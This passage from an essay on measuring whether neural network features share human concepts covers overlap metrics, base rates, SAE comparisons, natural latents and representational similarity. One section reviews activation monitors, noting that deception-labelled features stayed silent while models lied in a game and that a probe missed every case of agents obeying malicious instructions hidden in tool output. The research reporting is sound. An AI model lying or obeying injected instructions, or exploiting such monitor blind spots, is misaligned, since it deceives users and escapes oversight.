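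There is also evidence of variation outside the laboratory. *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings* derived word meanings separately from the posts of 500 Reddit users, who had each written at least 3.8 million words, and found significant differences between users. The concreteness of the words explained part of the variation. However, people who post about different subjects will use a word in different contexts even if they understand it the same way.

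### Language models and a shared story

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) adds language models to this kind of comparison. The researchers recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories in Mandarin, and then of 22 people listening to audio of the stories. A listener's brain activity partly follows the speaker's, and the researchers wanted to know which aspects of word meaning account for this.

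Twenty other people rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, time, animacy and emotion. Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words under the same instructions. For each set of ratings, the researchers estimated how the speaker's brain activity varied with the ratings and used that estimate to predict the listeners' activity. They then subtracted what they could predict from the sounds of the speech alone.

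The models' ratings and the human ratings all predicted the listeners' activity better than random ratings did, with no significant difference between them overall. But they differed in how the dimensions related to one another. Hong and colleagues mapped how strongly each dimension connected each region of the speaker's brain with each region of the listener's, then compared the ten maps with one another. Two dimensions with similar maps based on human ratings could have quite different maps based on a model's ratings. Animacy's position relative to the other dimensions differed most from the human results. Emotion had the least overlap between the activity explained by the models' ratings and the activity explained by the human ratings. Larger models did no better on emotion, although they were generally closer to people on the other dimensions.

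So a model can match people on a total score while differing from them on the parts that make it up. This is a good reason to distrust any single score for how closely a feature matches a concept. However, the result is limited because it concerns the ratings models give to words, not the features inside the models, and all five models were more than a year old when the study appeared.

The human ratings in the comparison were also averaged over 20 people. Marti and colleagues mention an old warning from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, that the "average person" may not resemble any actual participant. One person's ratings might also have been organised differently from the average. The models' differences from the human average would be much more striking if they were larger than one person's.

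### Agreement between people as a reference level

Features need the same comparison. Suppose a feature labelled "sarcasm" matches one reader's judgments on 80% of passages. If two readers agree with each other on 95%, the feature matches the first reader much less often than the second reader does. If the two readers also agree on only 80%, the feature matches the first reader as often as the second reader does, and this evidence gives no reason to say that the readers share a concept and the feature doesn't. Likewise, nobody can say how good the sentiment neuron's 92.30% is without knowing how often people would agree about those reviews.

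The reference level has to come from the task that the feature performs. The 12% for penguins would be the wrong level for a feature labelled "mentions of penguins", because people who disagree about what penguins resemble will still agree almost perfectly about which passages mention them. We also can't use the agreement rate between participants that Marti and colleagues report, which averaged 50% and went as low as 33%. If a fraction *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 50%, so the reported rate must measure something other than plain agreement.

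A feature can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose 80% of people give the majority answer on every passage, and the people who dissent vary at random. Two people then agree 68% of the time, but a feature that always matches the majority agrees with each person 80% of the time. That feature still might not represent any particular person's concept.

It also matters where the disagreements are. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) separate disagreement over borderline cases from disagreement that comes from different concepts. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, then asked 684 others to rate the emotions in them. When the researchers combined the ratings into positive and negative feeling, people disagreed most about the ambiguous faces, as expected.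 But their ratings of how well the word "happy" fitted varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. This may partly reflect how people use the top of a rating scale, and people can differ over how happy a face looks while agreeing that it is happy. Still, a feature that departs from its label only on passages that human readers also disagree about is a much better match than one with the same score that fails on obvious cases, as the coffee feature did on "coffin".

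People with different variants of a concept can still communicate. *Avoiding Conflict*, a 2021 paper on how speakers coordinate, also argues this. Duan and Lupyan tested how such differences affect communication with a game in which one person wrote three clues to a word and another tried to guess it. Pairs whose similarity judgments were more alike did modestly better.

A defender of exact sharing therefore has to choose what sharing a concept requires. If it requires the same similarities and associations, exact sharing is probably rare among people, and it would be unreasonable to demand it of a feature. If it only requires thinking about the same things, as Schroeter and Schroeter hold, then people share the concept of a penguin despite the differences Marti and colleagues found. But in that case, no level of agreement with human judgments can establish that a feature shares the concept.

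## Measuring how far a feature overlaps a concept

People can measure how closely a feature agrees with human judgments even if they doubt that such agreement makes a concept shared. The usual method is to compare the cases where the feature is active with the cases where the concept is present. For a language model, the cases are often *tokens*, the words and pieces of words into which the model divides text. Someone has to decide which tokens count as instances of the concept and how strongly the feature must activate to count as active.

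Suppose a researcher checks a feature labelled "coffee" on 10,000 tokens. Readers have marked 100 of them as mentions of coffee. The feature is active on 80 tokens, including 60 of the marked ones.

| | Coffee | Not coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | a = 60 | b = 20 |
| Feature inactive | c = 40 | d = 9,880 |

All the common measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
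|---|---|---|
| Precision | a / (a + b) | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Recall | a / (a + c) | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | a / (a + b + c) | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 120/180 = 0.67 |
| Correlation | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 9,940/10,000 = 0.994 |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the feature is active. IoU is the number of tokens where the feature is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which drops sharply if either is low. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). F1 and IoU therefore always rank features in the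 same order, and an F1 of 0.67 is equivalent to an IoU of 0.50. Correlation is 1 when the feature is active on exactly the tokens where the concept is present, and 0 when the overlap is only what chance would predict, which here is less than one token. Researchers can also calculate correlation from the feature's activation levels, without a cut-off.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a feature matches a rare concept. The score of 0.994 comes mostly from tokens that have nothing to do with coffee and leave the feature inactive, which make up 9,880 of the 9,940 correct tokens. A feature that was never active would score 0.99. The sentiment neuron's 92.30% is more informative because half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score only 50%.

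### Different mismatches with the same score

We can compare the coffee feature with two others. One is active on 50 of the 100 coffee tokens and on no others. The second is active on all 100 coffee tokens and on 100 non-coffee tokens.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Too narrow | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
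| Too broad | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

These features have different faults, but the IoU does not distinguish them and the correlation hardly helps. The narrow feature might be active only on espresso, and the broad one on every hot drink. If we relabelled them "espresso" and "hot drinks", each could have an IoU of 1. A feature that partially matches one human concept can therefore completely match another, and a believer in exact sharing would probably describe these cases that way. The original feature misses some examples of its concept and is active on some non-examples, and no obvious change of label would remove both kinds of error.

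Reporting precision and recall separately shows the kind of mismatch but not its cause. The 50 tokens that the narrow feature misses may be scattered at random, or a more specific feature may be active on them instead, which is called absorption. The measures also treat all errors alike. Activity on "tea" counts as much against the coffee feature as activity on "coffin", because overlap ignores similarity between things that don't overlap. One error may also matter far more than another, as with the hidden tiger. Finding out why the errors occur, how close they are to the concept, and how much they matter requires reading the tokens on which the feature and the label disagree.

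### Testing the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues think most failures of labels come down to a label that is too general or too specific for what the neuron does. In their example, a neuron is active on pictures of dogs and cats, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect precision, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The label "dog" has perfect recall, because the neuron is active on every dog. Only "pet" has both. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. The words keep their earlier meanings here.)

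They turned this into two tests of the measures. In the first, they took the correct concept for a neuron and deleted half of its labels at random, which imitates a concept that is too specific. In the second, they added labels to random inputs until the correct concept had twice as many, which imitates a concept that is too general. A reliable score should fall in both tests. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over vision and language models.

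| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Adding labels can't lower precision, since every activation that had the concept before still has it. Recall barely changes when a random half of the coffee labels is removed, because the feature is active on about the same share of the remaining coffee tokens. Accuracy changes too little to be useful because most concepts are rare. If a feature is active on exactly the 100 coffee tokens and the number of labels is doubled, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 whatever the sample size, but accuracy falls only to 0.99 in a sample of 10,000 tokens and to 0.9999 in a sample of a million.

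Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tried, five passed both tests: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. They also tried the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a network's last layer, which each stand for one of the network's output categories. On a scale where 1 means every correct label outscored every incorrect one, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and F1 both averaged 0.81, and accuracy averaged 0.72. They suggest that correlation did better because using a cut-off discards information about how active the neuron was.

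Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the tests is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. A measure can pass without showing *how* a label is wrong. For example, if a feature matches its concept perfectly, deleting half the labels and doubling their number both give an IoU of 0.5. All these measures also concern only the inputs that activate a feature, so they can't show whether the network needs it. At best, they address the first of Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept.

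### The same feature on different data

The coffee feature was active on 20 of the 9,900 tokens that had nothing to do with coffee, a *false-positive rate* of about 0.2%. Suppose the researcher runs it on a million tokens of general text, of which only 100 mention coffee. If its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, it will be active on 60 of the coffee tokens and about 2,020 others. Precision falls from 75% to about 3%, IoU from 0.50 to 0.03, and correlation from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rises from 0.994 to 0.998.

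On a test set in which half the tokens mention coffee, the same feature would have a precision above 99% and an IoU of 0.60. So its degree of overlap with the concept can be 0.03, 0.50 or 0.60, even though the feature and the concept are the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by defining an explanation's faithfulness to a model as a matter of degree, always relative to some distribution of data.

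The overlap depends on how common the concept is in the sample, which is a problem for anyone who reads it as the degree to which a network shares a concept. Two friends who move to a town without cafés still share the concept of coffee as much as before. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common the concept is, so a supporter of graded sharing could use them instead, but both still depend on which tokens are in the sample. For example, a feature that wrongly activates on "coffin" would have a much higher false-positive rate on a text about funerals than on one about football.

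How researchers draw their samples also matters. Because concepts are rare, researchers often include extra inputs that strongly activate the feature. When Oikarinen and colleagues drew half of each sample this way, correlation no longer passed the test, because adding superfluous labels lowered it for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% on ordinary samples. They note that weighting the results to undo the oversampling would solve this.

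### Labelled features as alarms

Base rates matter most when someone uses a feature to detect something rare, such as a feature labelled "deception" to flag lies. At 3% precision and 60% recall, 97 of every 100 alarms would be false, and the feature would still miss 40 of every 100 lies. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable, so a monitor needs high recall at a low false-positive rate.

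Tests of such detectors often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used AUROC to test how well SAE features detect the concepts named in their labels. They took 500 labels at a time from SAEs for two small Google models and had another language model write passages that contained each concept, as well as harder passages that lacked the concept but used a related word in a different sense.

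| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counts of the words in the passage | 0.914 |
| SAE feature with that label | 0.695 |

The labelled features did much worse than a classifier that only counted words. Wu and colleagues partly attributed this to the labels, which language models had written and which tended to describe single words instead of more abstract ideas. The third row supports this explanation, because a feature with a different label often detected the concept well. Still, that feature was barely better than counting words. To imitate real text, the researchers also added 3,600 passages without the concept, so that only about 1% of passages contained it. The detectors ranked in much the same order, and the SAE features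 still did poorly.

Better labels probably wouldn't be enough. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on up to 128 SAE features at once, so the labels played no part, and compared them on 113 tasks with classifiers trained without an SAE. Choosing the best method for each task gave no better results on average when the SAE classifiers were among the options, even when the concept was in only 5% of the examples. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) reports that single coordinates taken directly from a model beat the average trained SAE feature in all 18 comparisons, though by as little as 0.0002 in AUROC. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

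Some results are more favourable to SAEs. In *ConceptScope* (2025), single SAE features detected visual attributes in images with an average F1 of 0.72, better than the alternatives in that study. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a report by the interpretability company Goodfire on its own work, describes SAE classifiers that look for personal information in the traffic of AI agents. Trained on synthetic data, these classifiers generalised to real data much better than other probes did. *Position* (2025) suggests that, across the mixed results on SAEs, they do badly when people already know which concept they want and better at finding concepts nobody had thought of. This is unsurprising, since a probe learns from examples of the concept, while an SAE learns only to reconstruct activations.

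For a concept like deception, low recall may be the bigger worry. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found in a small preliminary test that most features with labels about deception stayed inactive while models lied in a game.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested two monitors that combined a model's activations with the visible text, setting their thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them. The monitor for requests the model would go on to refuse had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72%. A third monitor used only activations to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38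 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and treats this result as inconclusive. A high AUROC can coexist with a low catch rate because AUROC averages over all pairs of dangerous and safe cases, while the catch rate at a strict threshold depends on whether the dangerous cases outscore the highest-scoring safe ones.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who calculates the false-positive rate per token or message can therefore badly underestimate how often false alarms will interrupt people's work.

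### From a degree to a yes or no

Deciding whether to raise an alarm or keep a label requires turning a degree into a yes or no. In an influential early example, *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied networks that classify images. They assembled a collection of pictures in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appeared. They counted each unit in a network as active at the 0.5% of locations where its activity was highest, then calculated its intersection over union (IoU) with every concept. If the best IoU was above 0.04, they called the unit a detector for that concept.

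Freiesleben objects that the IoU threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low, that Bau and colleagues don't explain it, and that even their best examples reach only about 0.30. In one network, as many as 37 units counted as airplane detectors. The threshold is indeed low, since an IoU of 0.04 means precision and recall are both under 8% when the unit and the concept cover areas of the same size.

An IoU of 0.04 is still well above chance. Two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5% of the pictures would have an IoU of only about 0.0025, so 0.04 is some 16 times the chance level. High scores are also impossible for large concepts. Each unit counts as active at only about 0.5% of locations, so a concept that covers 10% of the area can't have an IoU much above 0.05 with any unit, even one that is active only on that concept. When Bau and colleagues replaced the units in one layer with random combinations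 of them, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Passing the threshold for airplanes is therefore evidence that a unit is connected with them, but calling the unit an airplane detector suggests much more than that.

Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they report that the threshold affected the number of detectors but not which networks had more. Almost any reasonable threshold works for that purpose. Researchers can also use a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a minimum precision for features, calculates how many of a concept's instances the qualifying features cover together, and repeats this for minimums from 0.30 to 0.98.

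Whoever bears the costs of an alarm's errors should choose its threshold. Suppose dealing with a false alarm costs $1 and catching a real case saves $50. At 3% precision, the 60 real cases save $3,000 and the 2,020 false alarms cost $2,020, so the alarm is worth having. If catching a case saved only $20, the alarm would lose money. *ConceptScope* chooses the threshold that gives the highest F1, which ignores this difference in costs because F1 gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight.

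Whoever sets a limit on false alarms also needs enough data to enforce it. Gao calculates that enforcing a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent safe cases. If 5% of all safe cases scored above some level, the chance that 59 independent safe cases would all score below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So someone who sets the threshold at the highest of 59 safe scores can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 safe cases, too few even for a 10% limit. The threshold may also stop keeping false alarms within the limit when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC hardly moved, and recommends measuring that rate directly on prompts known to be harmless.

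Practical consequences can't settle whether a network has the concept of coffee. Someone who believes in exact sharing can treat a high IoU as evidence that it does, but can hardly say that the network acquires the concept when the IoU rises from 0.039 to 0.041. Brigandt's moderate holism fits thresholds better because it lets a concept's boundary depend on the purpose of an inquiry. Someone who believes in graded sharing doesn't need a threshold, but has to say which measure and data the degree is based on.

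Deciding whether a concept is present usually involves a cut-off too, such as counting it as present when at least half of the readers say it is. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people marked whether ambition was present in 397 short texts and envy in 500, and could call a text borderline. Agreement among such readers is the reference level for any threshold.

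## Translating between two learned representations

The overlap measures require people to mark where a concept occurs. Researchers can compare two networks without this marking by showing both the same inputs and looking for a rule, or *map*, that turns one network's activations into the other's. In this mathematical form of the translation account, the map is the translation, so the result of the comparison depends on which maps researchers allow.

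### Simple and flexible maps

A linear map predicts each activation in the second network as a weighted sum of the activations in the first. An orthogonal map is stricter, because it can only rotate or reflect the space and so preserves all distances and angles. One-to-one matching is stricter still, because it pairs each feature with only one feature in the other network.

At the other extreme, the map can be any function. Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 reviews a different random number. A lookup table can translate those numbers perfectly into "favourable" and "unfavourable", or into the activations of any other network, but all the information about the reviews comes from the table. Even a linear map can usually fit any targets exactly if the network has at least as many neurons as there are reviews. Both maps would fail on new reviews.

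*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem extends to *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network lead to the same output. This test looks much more demanding than a probe, which only reads activations.

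In one of the tasks, a text introduces Juana and Kristi, Kristi gives something away, and the model has to predict that Juana receives it. The algorithm has one internal variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Replacing its value with the one from a text in the other order makes the algorithm give the other name. The model passes if transplanting the matching part of its activations also switches its answer.

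Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that in every layer, each possible output can be produced by some set of activations. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so the map can run the algorithm itself and choose activations that make the network give the same output.

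The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also found matches in networks that could not. Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned to predict the right name. With a flexible map, the match was perfect for models of every size with random, untrained weights. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a flexible enough map achieved a nearly perfect match throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

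When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names it hadn't been trained on, it did badly, which suggests that much of the apparent match came from memorising. But other maps did generalise to new examples, so an ordinary held-out test won't always expose the problem.

We therefore learn very little from the claim that a translation exists until someone specifies which maps are permitted. Most researchers permit only linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks don't always do so, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Quine's linguist had the same difficulty choosing between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage".

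### Matching features one to one

One-to-one matching is unlikely to produce a false translation, but it can easily miss a real one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used it to compare SAEs that were trained on the same model's activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

They matched features with the *Hungarian algorithm*, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose the cosines between two features from each SAE are as follows:

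| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both A features are most similar to B1, but only one can be matched to it. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing.

Each SAE feature has a decoder direction and an encoder direction, which is used to detect the feature. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a small language model, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, so the exact cut-off probably matters less here than it did in *Network Dissection*.

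Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these "orphan" features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE, with a cosine of only 0.10, was active on short strings of letters inside longer words. Overlap between SAEs increased with longer training and was higher for some older SAE designs, but it fell as the dictionaries grew.

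Both SAEs reconstruct the same activations from the same language model, so the absence of a matching feature in one of them doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. You could translate a whole state from one dictionary to the other, with some loss, by decoding it with the first SAE and encoding the result with the second. This could work even if many individual features had no counterpart, just as a phrase can translate a word that has no single-word equivalent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

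This may partly be a fault of current SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that a feature-by-feature map between two SAEs does exist under certain assumptions. One is that features occur in varied enough combinations that, for each feature, some two combinations share that feature and no other. If "coffee" and "cup" always occurred together, nothing in the data would separate them.

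### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when someone can be sure in advance that a translation between two systems exists. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains X₁ and X₂ using *latent variables*, quantities in its model that it doesn't observe directly. Alice wants to know whether Bob's latent fixes the value of hers, whatever latent he uses.

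The theorem relies on two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂, so the latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. You can measure it from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once you know it, you can infer almost nothing about the positions of the molecules in one part from those in a distant part.

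If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then hers is a function of his. Bob's latent contains all the information X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's is part of that information because of redundancy. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from either. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other.

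Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and X₁ and X₂ are the results of two flips. The coin's type is a natural latent because you can learn it from either flip, and once you know it, seeing one flip gives you no more information about the other.

Now suppose the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and both kinds are equally likely. Mediation still holds, but one flip no longer settles which coin it is. Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If X₁ and X₂ each leave ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits, plus any error in his mediation condition. The guarantee gets much better if X₁ and X₂ are sets of several flips:

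| Flips in each set | Uncertainty after seeing one set (bits) | Most that Bob's latent can leave (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The uncertainty before any flips is one bit, so a guarantee of 0.94 bits is almost useless, while a guarantee of 0.09 bits means that Bob's latent nearly determines the answer.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin that could have any bias, flipped in two sets of 1,000. One agent tracks the exact bias, and the other tracks only whether a set came out mostly heads or mostly tails. The exact bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the translation works in only one direction, because knowing that most flips were heads doesn't tell you whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time. The majority is redundant but doesn't mediate, so it isn't a natural latent.

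The main criticism of the theory is that it requires Alice and Bob to make *identical* predictions about X₁ and X₂, which a person and a language model hardly ever do. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, which applies the theory to word meanings, illustrates the problem with two runs of a clustering algorithm, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 irises. According to the theory, knowing a flower's cluster in one run should leave at most 0.366 or 0.444 bits of uncertainty about its cluster in the other, depending on the direction. The actual figure was 0.222 bits in both directions, out of a total of about 1.57. This is encouraging, but the two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, and according to the essay, the theory can't yet allow for such differences. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe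 into X₁ and X₂.

The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be, so a version of Sutter and colleagues' problem applies here too. Bob's latent could even be a complete record of every flip. That would determine which coin it was, but it would be odd to say that Bob shared Alice's concept if he had never thought about bias. The two-way result is better evidence of sharing because it rules out this case. A complete record isn't a natural latent, because you can't recover all the flips from half of them.

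### Comparing whole spaces

Researchers can also compare two networks without finding a map between them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes first-order similarity, where the representation of "dog" in one system resembles its counterpart in the other, from second-order similarity, where "dog" relates to the other representations in the same way in both. Two networks can have second-order similarity even if no neuron or direction in one resembles anything in the other.

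*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures second-order similarity as Laakso and Cottrell did, by correlating the two systems' tables of differences between inputs.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses tables of similarities instead. In its linear form, researchers first subtract each neuron's average activation. The similarity of two inputs is then the product of their activations, summed over all neurons. If K and L are the tables for the two networks,

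CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 if they are proportional. If each network has only one neuron, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two neurons.

RSA and CKA summarise the whole space. *Mutual nearest neighbours* is a more local measure. It finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network and calculates the share that appear on both lists, ignoring how far away the neighbours are.

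In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used measures like these to argue for the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality. Their most striking evidence was that the representations of language models and image models became more alike with scale. To compare them, they gave the image models pictures and the language models the matching captions, then checked whether pictures that were close together in an image model had captions that were close together in a language model.

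*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks score higher on some of these measures even when their representations are unrelated. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA between unrelated activations rises with the number of neurons. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 chances of a high score, and deeper models give more.

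To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, found the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold that the shuffled scores exceeded only about 5% of the time, then rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

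Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they no longer saw linear CKA increase systematically with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation with capability stayed at about 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other. They found no such agreement about distances, even between close neighbours.

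*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is global but also depends on the sizes of similarities. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores size. For each model, it joins all the inputs into one network with the shortest possible total link length, then counts the links that two models share. After the same correction, agreement on the links also increased with the models' capability. It weakened when the links' lengths had to agree too. At a setting where a 10% mismatch in length reduces a link's contribution by about 60%, the score fell to 35% of its original value, and the score for nearest neighbours fell to 39%.

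The result about distances is convincing, but the claim of global agreement is less so. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. Two models with the same nearest neighbours will therefore share many of the links, which helps explain why the two measures had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

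Agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the sample, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it drops as researchers add pictures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the drop to the measure. An input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger sample, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. But *Back into Plato's Cave* also reports that image and language models agree nearly as well as two models of the same kind on broad categories, and less well on the order of items within a category. For example, they might agree that a picture of an espresso belongs with other drinks, but not on which drink is most like it.

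The captions matter too, because a caption leaves out much of what is in the picture. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that correcting for differences between captions of the same scene changes which models appear most similar. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) find that more capable recent models still have more similar representations if the captions are clean and informative, but image and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. This is good evidence for partial convergence, although a similarity score for the whole space doesn't show which concepts the models share.

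### Comparing sets of concepts

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) compare concepts without pairing them up. For each layer of a language model, they group tokens with similar activations and treat each group as a concept. A token can belong partly to a concept, or to no concept at all. In the median case, about 45% of tokens belonged to at least one concept.

Their score is the fraction of token pairs that two models treat the same way, either grouping both tokens together or keeping them apart. Suppose one model groups "espresso" with "latte" and "coffin" with "casket", while another groups "espresso", "latte" and "coffin" together and leaves "casket" alone. The four words make six pairs, and the models agree on three of them: both group "espresso" with "latte", and both separate "casket" from each of those two words. The score is therefore 0.5. It can be computed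 without deciding which concept in the second model corresponds to the first model's concept of coffee.

By this measure, Qwen models of different sizes were very similar to one another, but models from different families were not. Concepts covering both English and Mandarin were most common in Qwen, less common in Llama and absent from GPT-2.

Like accuracy, the score can be high without meaningful agreement, because most pairs of tokens belong to different groups. If two models each sorted tokens at random into 100 equal groups, they would agree on about 98% of pairs. The formula also treats two tokens that belong to no concept as if they shared one. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing pairs of models than for measuring what percentage of concepts two models share.

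*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) separates two standards that earlier work often treated as one. Suppose two models each have their own SAE, with features numbered so that feature 5 in one should correspond to feature 5 in the other. *Translation* succeeds if encoding an input with the first SAE and decoding the result with the second gives the second model's activations. *Concept consistency* requires both SAEs to give the same feature activities for the same input.

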